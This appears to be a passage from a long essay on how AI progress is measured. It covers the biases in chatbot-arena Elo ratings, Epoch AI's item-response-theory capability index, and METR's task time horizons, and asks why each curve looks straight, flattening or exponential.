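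That apparent slowdown is hard to reconcile with other tests from the same months. The best score on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup rose from 0.5% to around 80%, but the model with that score, Claude Fable 5.2, is one point below Opus 4.6 on Arena's text leaderboard. GPT-6 Astra, added in September, isn't in the top 15. Either the newest models are barely better at everyday chat, or everyday chat no longer reveals the difference. The second explanation probably accounts for more of this, because of ties and voters.

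### What can bend an arena's curve

**Ties.** Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that 30–40% of the battles in three sets of arena data were ties. The arena's method counted each tie as half a win and half a loss, which pulls the two ratings together. This suits ties between equally good models, but ties were almost as common between models with very different ratings as between close ones. They were also 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. Ignoring ties when updating the ratings improved predictions of later battles by 0.5–3%, depending on the rating system. That gain is small, but deleting the same number of battles at random produced none.

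Suppose voters compare each of the five invented models with its predecessor on the five-minute tasks and call a tie whenever both succeed or both fail. If a tie counts as half a win, the four yearly gaps are 47, 114, 114 and 47 Elo points instead of 261 each. Steady progress looks like an S-curve again because the best two models tie on nearly 80% of the tasks.

A voter who can't judge which of two answers is better may still pick one. If 40% of votes are coin flips, a model that wins all the remaining votes still gets only 80% of the total, which is an Elo lead of 241 points. A 400-point lead in the remaining votes would show up as 187 points overall, and an 800-point lead as 234. Visitors who ask for a recipe or a birthday message will often be unable to judge which of today's models gave the better answer. In November 2025, Arena introduced Arena Expert, a separate leaderboard built from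 the 5.5% of prompts that demand the most specialised reasoning, and reported that it separates the models more sharply.

Elo ratings are relative to the pool of opponents, so they can't show an improvement that everyone shares. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) reports that in human chess, after much stronger engines became freely available in 2020, the share of draws rose by about four percentage points while the distribution of ratings changed little. Players rated 2000 after the pandemic drew about as often as players rated 2144 had before it.

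AI leaderboards are better protected, because a released model usually stays the same and can serve as a fixed reference point as long as voters keep comparing it with other models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models to voters, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. When a new model is never compared directly with GPT-4, its lead over GPT-4 has to be estimated through a chain of models in between, and the method assumes that leads add up along the chain.

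Arena's prompts have also changed since May 2026, when it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it converts into battles. These prompts tend to be longer and harder, and Arena uses only the votes that show a clear preference. The resulting drop in ties should widen the rating gaps between models even if the models haven't changed.

Voters reward presentation as well as content. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the arena, introduced "style control", which adds answer length and the number of headings, bold phrases and list items to the fit. The ratings then estimate how a model would do if its answers looked like its opponent's. On hard prompts, this moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet level with the leading ChatGPT model and Llama 3.1 405B up to third. The adjustment can also discount real quality, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more.

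Developers can privately test unreleased models under code names and publish only the one they choose. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such models from Meta before the release of Llama 4. A measured rating is partly skill and partly luck, so the highest of many ratings tends to be a lucky one. To test this, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model, which got 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1,097 and 1,059.

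Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, and that the paper's simulation, which produced much larger gains, rested on an arbitrary choice of spread. Arena estimates a boost of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which fades as new votes come in. Both sides have a stake, since several of the paper's researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena is right that the gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise, but a developer who can publish the better of two noisy results benefits from that noise. An 11-point boost matters on the November leaderboard, where that gap separates fifth place from thirteenth, but it matters little to the overall gain of 222 or more points since GPT-4.

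Private testing also gives developers real users' prompts. Singh and colleagues found that training a model partly on arena data raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The Elo formula converts that to a gain of about 200 points, but the training did little for other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge instead of people. The result still suggests that a model can gain many points by learning what this kind of voter likes.

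### Contests and other work

There is a strong case that Elo is the natural scale for games. Being good at chess mostly means beating people at chess, so the odds of winning are close to the ability itself. Bradley-Terry strengths also have a true zero (a player who always loses), so it makes sense to say that one player is twice as strong as another.

An Elo gap measures the size of a lead relative to the luck in each contest. If two sprinters run very consistently and one is always 1% faster, that sprinter wins nearly every race, and the Elo gap is enormous. Ratings can also rise because the models became more consistent or because the judges became more careful. A 400-point lead means winning about ten times out of eleven, but most work isn't a contest, and a customer who prefers one translator's work that often may find both translations usable. Such a lead on a coding leaderboard therefore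 doesn't mean that a model is ten times as useful to a software company.

Item response theory, roughly speaking, treats each benchmark question as an opponent that a model beats by answering correctly. The odds then describe success on those questions, and how they relate to the wider skill is as uncertain as before.

### Chess engines and the limits of Elo

Elo ratings have no theoretical maximum, but chess engines have come close to a practical one. According to the FAQ of Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, games between top engines that start from balanced positions end in draws almost 100% of the time. An engine that won 19 games out of 100, lost 2 and drew 79 would have clearly outplayed its opponent. Its Elo lead would be only about 60 points if draws count as half wins, but about 390 if only decisive games count.

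The chess tester Stefan Pohl reports a 1,000-game match from balanced openings in which Stockfish 16 beat the engine Torch 1 by 15 Elo points, with 64 wins, 20 losses and 916 draws. An engine that drew 99 games out of 100 against a perfect player and lost the other would be less than 4 points behind it. Further improvement would barely change the engine's rating, however much better it became at finding difficult moves.

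Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may consult engines, has the same problem. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) found that draws become more likely as players get stronger, and are nearly inevitable among the strongest. The results then gave the Elo-based system little information about the players' relative strength.

Chess engine testers respond as benchmark writers do, by making the test harder. They start games from positions that already favour one side, which produces more wins and losses and larger Elo gaps between the same engines. Even with balanced openings, the lead in Pohl's tests was 15 Elo points with one set and 24 with another. An Elo point therefore has a fixed meaning only for a given kind of contest. Adding harder prompts to a chatbot arena could make its Elo curve bend upwards even if the pace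 of progress stayed the same.

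## Can many benchmarks be joined into one capability scale?

No single test covers the whole history of language models. MMLU no longer separates the leading models, and ARC-AGI-3, which does, was too hard for earlier ones. To draw one line from GPT-4 to GPT-6, researchers have to combine results from tests that different models took. Exam boards have the same problem when two groups of pupils take different exams. They usually use item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together.

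### Ability and difficulty on one line

The simplest of these is the Rasch model, which bears the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives every test-taker an ability *θ* and every question a difficulty *d*, and assumes that only the gap between them affects the chance of a correct answer:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − d)))

This is the Elo rating formula with a question in place of the second player, so each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor, however hard the question is.

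That property lets researchers compare models that never took the same test. Suppose models A and B take an old test whose questions are all equally hard, and score 27% and 73%. Their log-odds are −1 and 1, so B is 2 units more able than A. B and a newer model, C, then take a harder test and score 12% and 50%. Their log-odds are −2 and 0, so C is 2 units above B and 4 units above A. B's log-odds fell from 1 to −2 between the tests, so the harder test is 3 units more difficult. Researchers can check these results by running the missing tests, where A should score about 2% on the harder test and C about 95% on the old one.

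The Rasch model also assumes that every question separates strong test-takers from weak ones equally sharply. The two-parameter model drops that assumption by adding a discrimination, *α*:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − d)))

A model whose ability is one unit above a question's difficulty answers correctly 88% of the time if the discrimination, α, is 2, but only 62% of the time if α is 0.5. For a whole benchmark, discrimination mostly reflects how much the questions vary in difficulty. The score rises quickly over a narrow range of ability if the questions are about equally hard, and slowly if they run from trivial to nearly impossible.

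Discrimination makes the chain from A to C harder to build. If the harder test has an α of 2, the log-odds gap of 2 between B and C is only 1 unit of ability, so C is 3 units above A instead of 4. Estimating the harder test's α takes a second model that took both tests, because B's results alone aren't enough. If the two models are 1 apart in log-odds on the old test and 2 apart on the harder one, the harder test is twice as steep.

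### How Epoch built its ruler

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the two-parameter model to AI. The researchers work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which funded the project, and Epoch uses their approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They treat each benchmark as if it were a single question with partial credit:

score(m, b) = σ( α_b (C_m − D_b) )

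Here *m* is a model, *b* is a benchmark, and σ is the logistic function. *C* is the model's capability, and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, meaning the capability at which a model would score 50%. The slope, *α*, is the benchmark's discrimination.

They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, after dropping models with three or fewer results. More than four fifths of the 6,802 possible pairs of model and benchmark had no score. A program started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values.

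Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or units. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem. Ho and colleagues removed it by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65.

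Epoch later rescaled its scores so that GPT-5 has 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130. Their original gap of 0.84 became 20 points, so one original unit equals about 24 new points. At that rate, GPT-4's original score of 1.60 converts to 125, close to its current 126.

The single number predicts most results fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula accounted for 71% of the variation between models on average, and 81% on those with more than 40. The prediction errors show that models specialise somewhat. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models on images as well as text, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

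### Where the index stands

The index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. It still includes saturated tests such as WinoGrande and MMLU because they extend the series further back in time, as Epoch AI explained when it launched the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change of method that makes the margins of error easier to justify and allows direct comparisons between models.

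These are some of the scores that Epoch AI had on 1 September 2026, all for models that set a record on release:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
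| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

From September 2024 to June 2026, the scores of the 13 reasoning models that set records stay within about 2 points of a straight line that rises 14 points a year. The scores of record-setting models without long reasoning rose by only 6 points a year, and researchers disagree about whether the models or the tests caused the change.

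The line closely predicted the score of a model released after Epoch fitted it. It gave about 166 for late September 2026, and Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 162. One accurate prediction is modest evidence. No new model beat Claude Fable 5 from June to mid-August, so the record fell about 2 points below the line before Astra caught up. Scores also change when Epoch refits its statistical model, and GPT-5.6 Sol had been on 161 at the start of September. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that those two models topped the index in November.

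METR, best known for its time horizons, has also begun to use a modelled index, called MCI. It appears in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, which has a separate appendix on the modelling method alongside the diagnostics for time horizons.

### A straight line made of S-curves

The index can rise steadily while every test in it levels off. Suppose three benchmarks have difficulties of 0, 4 and 8, all with a slope of 1, and the best model gains 2 units of capability a year.

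| Year | Capability | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 2% | 0% |
| 3 | 2 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 50% | 2% |
| 5 | 6 | 99.8% | 88% | 12% |
| 6 | 8 | 100% | 98% | 50% |

Each test gives useful information for about three years. Before that it is too hard for every model, and afterwards it is too easy. The fit estimates the early gains mainly from test 1 and the later ones from tests 2 and 3, and it recovers the steady rate of 2 units a year.

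The method doesn't force the index to rise in a straight line. If the annual gains had been 2, 3 and then 4 units, it would have bent upwards. Ho and colleagues used neither release dates nor computing power in the fit, yet the record rose in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year, so the trend reflects a real regularity in the scores. As in the five-model example, though, a straight line in ability means exponential growth in the odds of success. At 14 points a year, or about 0.59 of the original units, the odds grow 1.8-fold a year on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and nearly sixfold on one with a slope of 3.

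### Where the spacing comes from

In the model, a rise from 50% to 88% is as large a gain in ability as a rise from 88% to 98% because the link function, the curve that connects ability to scores, is logistic. Researchers use the logistic function by convention. Other S-shaped curves also run from 0% to 100% but space the same three scores differently, so the scores alone don't show that the two gains are equal.

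| Link function | From 50% to 88% | From 88% to 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Normal (the running total of a bell curve) | 1.18 | 0.92 |
| p = 1 − e^(−e^x) | 1.12 | 0.64 |
| p = e^(−e^(−x)) | 1.70 | 1.94 |

The units differ from row to row, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. If a lab's models scored 50%, 88% and 98% in successive years, its progress was steady by the first curve, slowed by the next two and sped up by the last.

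With many overlapping tests, the data can help to choose the curve that relates capability to score, but only if all the tests share one curve. Two models might score 50% and 88% on a hard test and 95% and 99.3% on an easy one. If the logistic curve is right and the tests are equally steep, both tests should give the same capability gap between the models, as they do here. A wrong curve would give two different gaps. The candidate curves differ most near 0% and 100%, so switching between them would probably change the gaps between neighbouring models more than it would change the broad rise since 2023.

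Benchmarks don't really share a curve, though. Some tests have a floor above 0% or a ceiling below 100%, and one that mixes easy questions with very hard ones may climb, pause and climb again. The more faithful model lets each benchmark have its own rising curve, *f_b*, so that the score is f_b(C). But then the spacing disappears. Take any function *g* that keeps the models in the same order, such as g(C) = e^C. Replace every capability by g(C), and give every benchmark a new curve that undoes *g* before applying the old one:

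f_b( g^(−1)( g(C) ) ) = f_b(C)

Every predicted score stays the same. Converting ability to strength in the five-model example was one such change, with *g* as the exponential function. The scores therefore determine capability only up to a monotonic transformation, meaning any change of scale that preserves the order.

The Rasch model avoids this by making the stronger assumption that every question has the same discrimination, so a unit of ability adds the same amount to the log-odds of a correct answer on every question. Researchers can check whether the answers fit this assumption, and if they do, the result is an interval scale for log-odds. Building one for AI would require dropping every benchmark whose slope is steeper or flatter than the rest, and the scale would still measure only how well models answer the remaining questions. Epoch's index keeps the varied benchmarks by letting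 their slopes differ, so a point on it doesn't correspond to any fixed change in the odds of success.

### Tests that follow the models

Benchmark designers write tests that distinguish between the models available at the time, and AI companies and evaluators choose which of those tests to run. The scale therefore changes along with the models it measures, which economists would call endogeneity. If each new test covered a narrower range of ability than the last, designers could unintentionally hide a slowdown.

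Item response theory can place an old test and a new one on the same scale by using models that took both to estimate how steeply scores on each test rise with ability. But designers aim a new test just above the best current models, so the models that took both usually score near the top of the old test and near the bottom of the new one, where small errors matter most.

Suppose only two models have scores on both an old test and a new one, and they score 95% and 98% on the old one. Their log-odds differ by 0.95. If 1% of the old test's questions have a wrong answer in the key, and both models miss them, the true gap is 1.42, about 50% larger. Scores on the new test then rise with capability only two thirds as steeply as they seemed to, so every later gain on it represents about 50% more progress. A 1% fault in the old test would change the measured speed of progress for as long as the new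 test stayed in use. Having more shared models helps, but it doesn't fully remove the error, because they were all scored on the same faulty test.

Ho and colleagues mention a related problem. The newest benchmarks have few high scores, so most of the scores lie on the flat part of the curve, and the fit probably overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are.

Schools have tried something similar, called vertical scaling, for decades. To track a child's mathematics from age 8 to age 14, test designers give neighbouring year groups some of the same questions and join the papers into one scale. Whether older children appear to learn more slowly can depend on which statistical method the designers choose, and no outside measure of mathematics can show which method is right. Test designers usually have many separate questions and thousands of pupils to work with, whereas Epoch has 41 benchmarks,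 each reduced to one data point per model, and most models have results for only some of them.

The mix of subjects can also change. A company whose models are strong in programming gains points when evaluators add programming tests, even if the models haven't changed. Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering on the same scale as the general one, so a model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as a typical model with 160 overall. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, according to Lee, but its 164 in software engineering was behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Fable would have ranked first on an index made only of programming tests. In September 2026, the research institute Ai2 released *BenchMIRT*, a tool for finding out, question by question, what benchmarks measure. It could show how the mix has changed, but researchers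 would still have to decide what the mix should be.

### From answering questions to being capable

Even a scale that perfectly measured the ability to answer benchmark questions would not directly measure ability at the work those questions stand for. A learner driver who gets 48 out of 50 on a written theory test is probably a somewhat safer driver than one who gets 40. We can conclude this from even a loose link between test scores and safe driving, but we would need a much tighter link to conclude that the first learner is 20% safer.

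AI capability adds another difficulty, because people don't agree on what it includes. Someone who wants help with proofs and someone who wants a reliable office assistant would judge the same models differently. There may be no single quantity for even a better index to measure, in which case no vertical axis could be the correct one for capability in general. Rival thermometers gave only slightly different readings, whereas the curve of AI progress can look straight, flattening or exponential depending on the measure.

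Ho and colleagues suggest two ways to interpret a unit of their scale, one of which is to compare it with the gaps between familiar models. GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4, and o1-mini is about half that distance above GPT-4. This helps people who have used both models, but the researchers doubt how far such intuitions can be trusted, or used to say what a model two such jumps beyond GPT-5 could do.

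Their other suggestion is to translate capability into METR's time horizons:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The formula gives just under 4 minutes for GPT-4, which is about right, and about 3 hours for GPT-5, which is somewhat too long. It accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons, compared with 62% for the typical single benchmark. Translating the index into task length makes a step on the index easier to picture, but it doesn't make the steps equal, because some tenfold increases in task length are much easier for models to achieve than others.

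Epoch's claim that a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale depends on the logistic curve and on the judgement of people who use the models. The claim is reasonable for nearby parts of the scale, which share many of the same tests and models, but weaker for parts that are further apart. On the index, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 24 points apart, and GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra are 16 points apart, but a different curve or mix of tests could change how those two gaps compare.

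Some comparisons don't depend on how the scale is spaced. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out in July 2026 with a score of 157.3. In Epoch AI's data, the record passed that level in March, when GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6, so Kimi K3 was about four months behind. Stretching or squeezing the scale would change both scores but not the dates. But Kimi K3's 90% range runs from 154.7 to 159.7, so the lag could be anywhere between about three and seven months.

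## Why do task time horizons grow exponentially?

METR's time horizon uses the same logistic curve as Epoch AI's index, but METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people rather than estimating it from the models' scores. Whether AI progress looks explosive or steady on METR's chart therefore depends a good deal on what human time means as a measure of difficulty.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

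*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's method, which uses 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are single actions that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. The rest take from about a minute to around 30 hours. People need about 1 minute to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia, 9 minutes to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, 56 minutes to write a script that converts data into another format, and 8 hours to speed up a trading program by writing custom code for graphics chips. A program scores every result.

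The researchers timed professionals on the longer tasks. These professionals had about five years' experience on average, used the same tools as the AI, and earned bonuses for beating one another's times. The researchers discarded failed attempts and took the geometric mean of the remaining times. If two people take 1 hour and 4 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours, which is twice the shorter time and half the longer one. The researchers had no usable timings for 21 tasks, so they estimated the length of those themselves.

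Each model could run Python and shell commands and attempted each task about eight times. Each attempt counted as a success or a failure. When the marking program gave a graded score, the pass mark was the level that people reached.

The last step is to fit a curve for each model:

P(success) = σ( α (log h − log t) )

Here *t* is the time people need for the task, σ is the logistic function, and α sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is *h*, because when *t* equals *h* the bracket is zero and the chance of success is one half. This is the two-parameter model from item response theory, with log *t* as the difficulty and log *h* as the ability. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

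Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the original study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and 59 minutes is about four times 15, so with natural logarithms α is almost exactly 1. The formula then simplifies to

P(success) = h / (h + t)

which is the Bradley-Terry formula for contests, with the horizon as the model's strength and the task length as its opponent's. For this model, each doubling of task length halves the odds of success.

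| Length of task for a person | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 66% |
| 59 minutes | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% |
| 4 hours | 20% |
| 8 hours | 11% |

A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average, and the rates for individual tasks can vary widely. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

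### The record so far

Kwa and colleagues applied the method to 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025. The 50% horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizons were about a fifth as long but doubled almost as fast, every 213 days.

In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people 8 hours or longer, from 14 to 31. For models since 2023, the new suite gave a doubling time of 131 days, compared with 165 on the old one. The estimates changed even though most of the models were the same. GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Raising the estimate for a newer model and lowering those for older ones both make the trend line steeper. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time was still 196 days.

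Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 revision added much longer tasks. It also added open-ended tasks that require judgement, on which models do worse, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the time horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, and that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

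| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.9-fold |
| November 2026 | recent models | about 3.6 months | about 10-fold |

The rows cover different periods and tasks, so the table alone doesn't show that progress sped up. But all three estimates are of exponential growth, which needs an explanation.

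### Steady marks, doubling minutes

Task time horizons grow exponentially partly because of how the tasks are spaced. Suppose a test has ten tasks that take people 1 minute, 2 minutes, 4 minutes and so on, up to 512 minutes. A model that can do every task up to 32 minutes solves six and scores 60%. A slightly better model solves one more, so it scores 70% and can do tasks of up to 64 minutes. Each ten-point gain on this test doubles the length of the longest task a model can do.

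METR's tasks take from about a second to around 30 hours, a range of nearly 17 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly across those doublings, each doubling of a model's horizon would add about 6 percentage points to its raw score, the share of tasks it solves. Models' actual scores do rise by about 6 points per doubling, so a model that solves 70% of the suite has a horizon about ten times as long as one that solves 50%. The relationship bends a little at a score of around 25%, where models run out of tasks that take less than a minute, but otherwise a steady rise in raw score corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon.

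Nguyen and Fithian reached a similar result with a different method. They estimated each AI model's ability on a log-odds scale, then stretched and shifted that scale to fit the logarithm of METR's horizons. The fit had an R² of 0.996, where 1 is an exact match. The fitted abilities were closer to METR's horizons than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizon estimates were.

The exponential trend depends on data as well as arithmetic. The fit doesn't use the models' release dates, so measured ability could have stalled or jumped from one release to the next. Kwa and colleagues also found that success falls with the logarithm of human time, which accounted for about 83% of the variation between tasks when they averaged success rates over all their models. If the log-odds of success had fallen by the same amount for every extra hour, instead of for every doubling, a steady gain in ability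 would have added a fixed number of hours to the horizon.

The raw score also has a ceiling. When a model is near 100%, solving one more task can change its estimated horizon a lot, so METR distrusts its own measurements above 16 hours on the older suite. Doubling the measurable range requires tasks that are twice as long, and people to time them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the others.

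### Why harder tasks take people so much longer

The logarithm could come from the people METR timed. An electrician may need a minute to replace a fuse, a quarter of an hour to find a loose connection, and a day or more to trace a fault that comes and goes. Each job is a step harder than the one before, but the time multiplies. If equal steps in difficulty always multiply the time by the same factor, then in suitable units

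time = e^(difficulty − skill)

Taking logarithms gives log *t* = difficulty − skill. If models can handle one more step of difficulty each year, their horizon grows by the same factor each year. Their ability improves linearly, and the growth becomes exponential only when METR expresses that ability in human minutes.

Research on human test-takers fits this account fairly well. Completion times, from split-second reactions to untimed online tests, tend to follow a lognormal distribution, so their logarithms form a bell curve. Psychologists often model these times with a formula much like the one above, in which a more able person finishes every task in the same fraction of the time a less able person needs.

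How long a task takes depends strongly on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues asked contractors to fix issues in METR's software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A "two-hour task" therefore takes two hours only for a newcomer to the project. If METR had timed maintainers throughout, and they had been faster by a constant factor, every horizon would be shorter but the doubling time would be the same, because dividing all the times by one number moves the line down on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope.

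*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, treating the human completion times as uncertain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The data couldn't rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the doubling time.

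The idea of equal steps in difficulty is the weak point, because nobody observes difficulty directly. Nguyen and Fithian inferred it from which tasks the AI models solved, and it rose almost linearly with the log of human time, except for a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. That supports the link between human time and difficulty. But they measured difficulty in log-odds, and another scale would fit the same results, as with ability and strength in the five-model example.

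Some tasks are also long without being hard. Nguyen and Fithian write that when METR tried its method on questions about videos, the time humans took had little correlation with AI success. Even an easy question takes a person an hour if answering it requires watching an hour of footage. Exponential growth in time horizons for software tasks therefore doesn't imply the same growth in every kind of work.

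### A risk that builds up along the way

A long task also gives an agent more chances to go wrong. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that accompanied the paper, observes that agents often seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge for a single step. The philosopher Toby Ord turned this idea into a half-life model. It assumes that an agent runs the same small risk of a fatal mistake, λ, in every minute's worth of human work that a task contains. The chance of success then decays with task length as a radioactive sample decays with time:

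P(success) = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t/h), where h = ln 2 / λ

The horizon *h* is the half-life, so halving the risk doubles the horizon. Cutting the risk from 1% to 0.5% per minute raises the horizon from 69 to 139 minutes.

The imaginary models whose error rate per step halves every year, from 8% down to 0.5%, show how this works in practice.

| Success per step | Longest task at 50% success | Longest task at 80% success |
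|---|---|---|
| 92% | 8 steps | 3 steps |
| 96% | 17 steps | 5 steps |
| 98% | 34 steps | 11 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.5% | 138 steps | 45 steps |

Both horizons roughly double every year. In this account, longer tasks have more steps, all equally hard, and nothing about people makes the curve exponential.

Ord's model fits METR's data reasonably well, but it underestimates success on long tasks. It implies that the 80% horizon is always about 32% of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet that would be 19 minutes, but METR's estimate is about 15. Across all the AI models, the typical ratio was closer to a fifth. Ord's model also predicts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 6% chance of completing a four-hour task and a 0.4% chance on an eight-hour one, while METR's logistic curve predicts 20% and 11%.

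GPT-5's results are stronger evidence against the idea that failures happen at random. If each attempt at a two-hour task had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time. In METR's tests, GPT-5 got the same result on every attempt for about two thirds of such tasks.

The formula can still hold if the risk of failure depends on the task rather than the attempt. Suppose a model can't do a certain fraction of the steps in software work. It fails any task that contains one of them, and a task with twice as many steps is more likely to contain one. The risk compounds over steps in the same way, but a model that fails a task once will usually fail it again. Human time then roughly measures the number of steps in a task, and the horizon doubles whenever the fraction of steps the model can't do halves.

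Both kinds of failure probably contribute. Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's o1, a later reasoning model. Twelve of GPT-4's failures came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with two of o1's. Recovering from mistakes lowers the risk of failure without any new knowledge. Half of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting too early, though its failures were on harder tasks than GPT-4's.

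Under the half-life model, time horizons grow exponentially if the risk of failure per unit of time halves at regular intervals. The model doesn't explain why the risk should fall this way, but one plausible reason is that developers have been exponentially increasing the data and computing power behind their models.

### How the straight index and the steep curve agree

Epoch AI's formula compares a model's capability with a benchmark's difficulty. METR's compares log *h* with log *t*, where *h* is the model's time horizon and *t* is the time a task takes humans. Capability in the first formula roughly corresponds to log *h* in the second, so a fixed gain on Epoch's index multiplies the horizon by a roughly fixed factor.

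The rates also agree. At 14 index points a year and 5 points per doubling, the horizon should double 2.8 times a year, or once every 130 days. METR's January estimate for models since 2023 was 131 days. The agreement is partly luck, because other estimates are shorter: METR's figure for models since 2024 was 89 days, and the reported November rate was 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Still, a line that looks gentle on the index implies that the horizon grows roughly sevenfold a year.

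GPT-6 Astra provides another check. It scores 16 points above GPT-5 on the index, which converts to 3.2 doublings, or a horizon nine times as long. That gives 21 hours using METR's original estimate for GPT-5, or 33 hours using the January estimate. METR measured a horizon of about a working week, somewhat longer than either figure, but on a different set of tasks.

The charts are consistent with each other, but that doesn't settle which one shows how fast AI is improving. The right measure of progress could be the time horizon itself or its logarithm.

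### Minutes of work or units of ability?

The argument for taking minutes at face value is that employers pay for work by the hour, so a job that takes a day costs about eight times as much as one that takes an hour. On this view, a model that can do jobs twice as long is about twice as useful, even if the change inside the model is small. Similarly, an airliner that can fly for 16 hours isn't obviously twice as good a piece of engineering as one that can fly for 8, but it can cross oceans that the other can't.

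As with the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5, treating the minutes as a measure of capability causes problems. METR estimates a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the 426-minute gain from one update to one company's model would be a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress, including the invention of language models and reasoning models.

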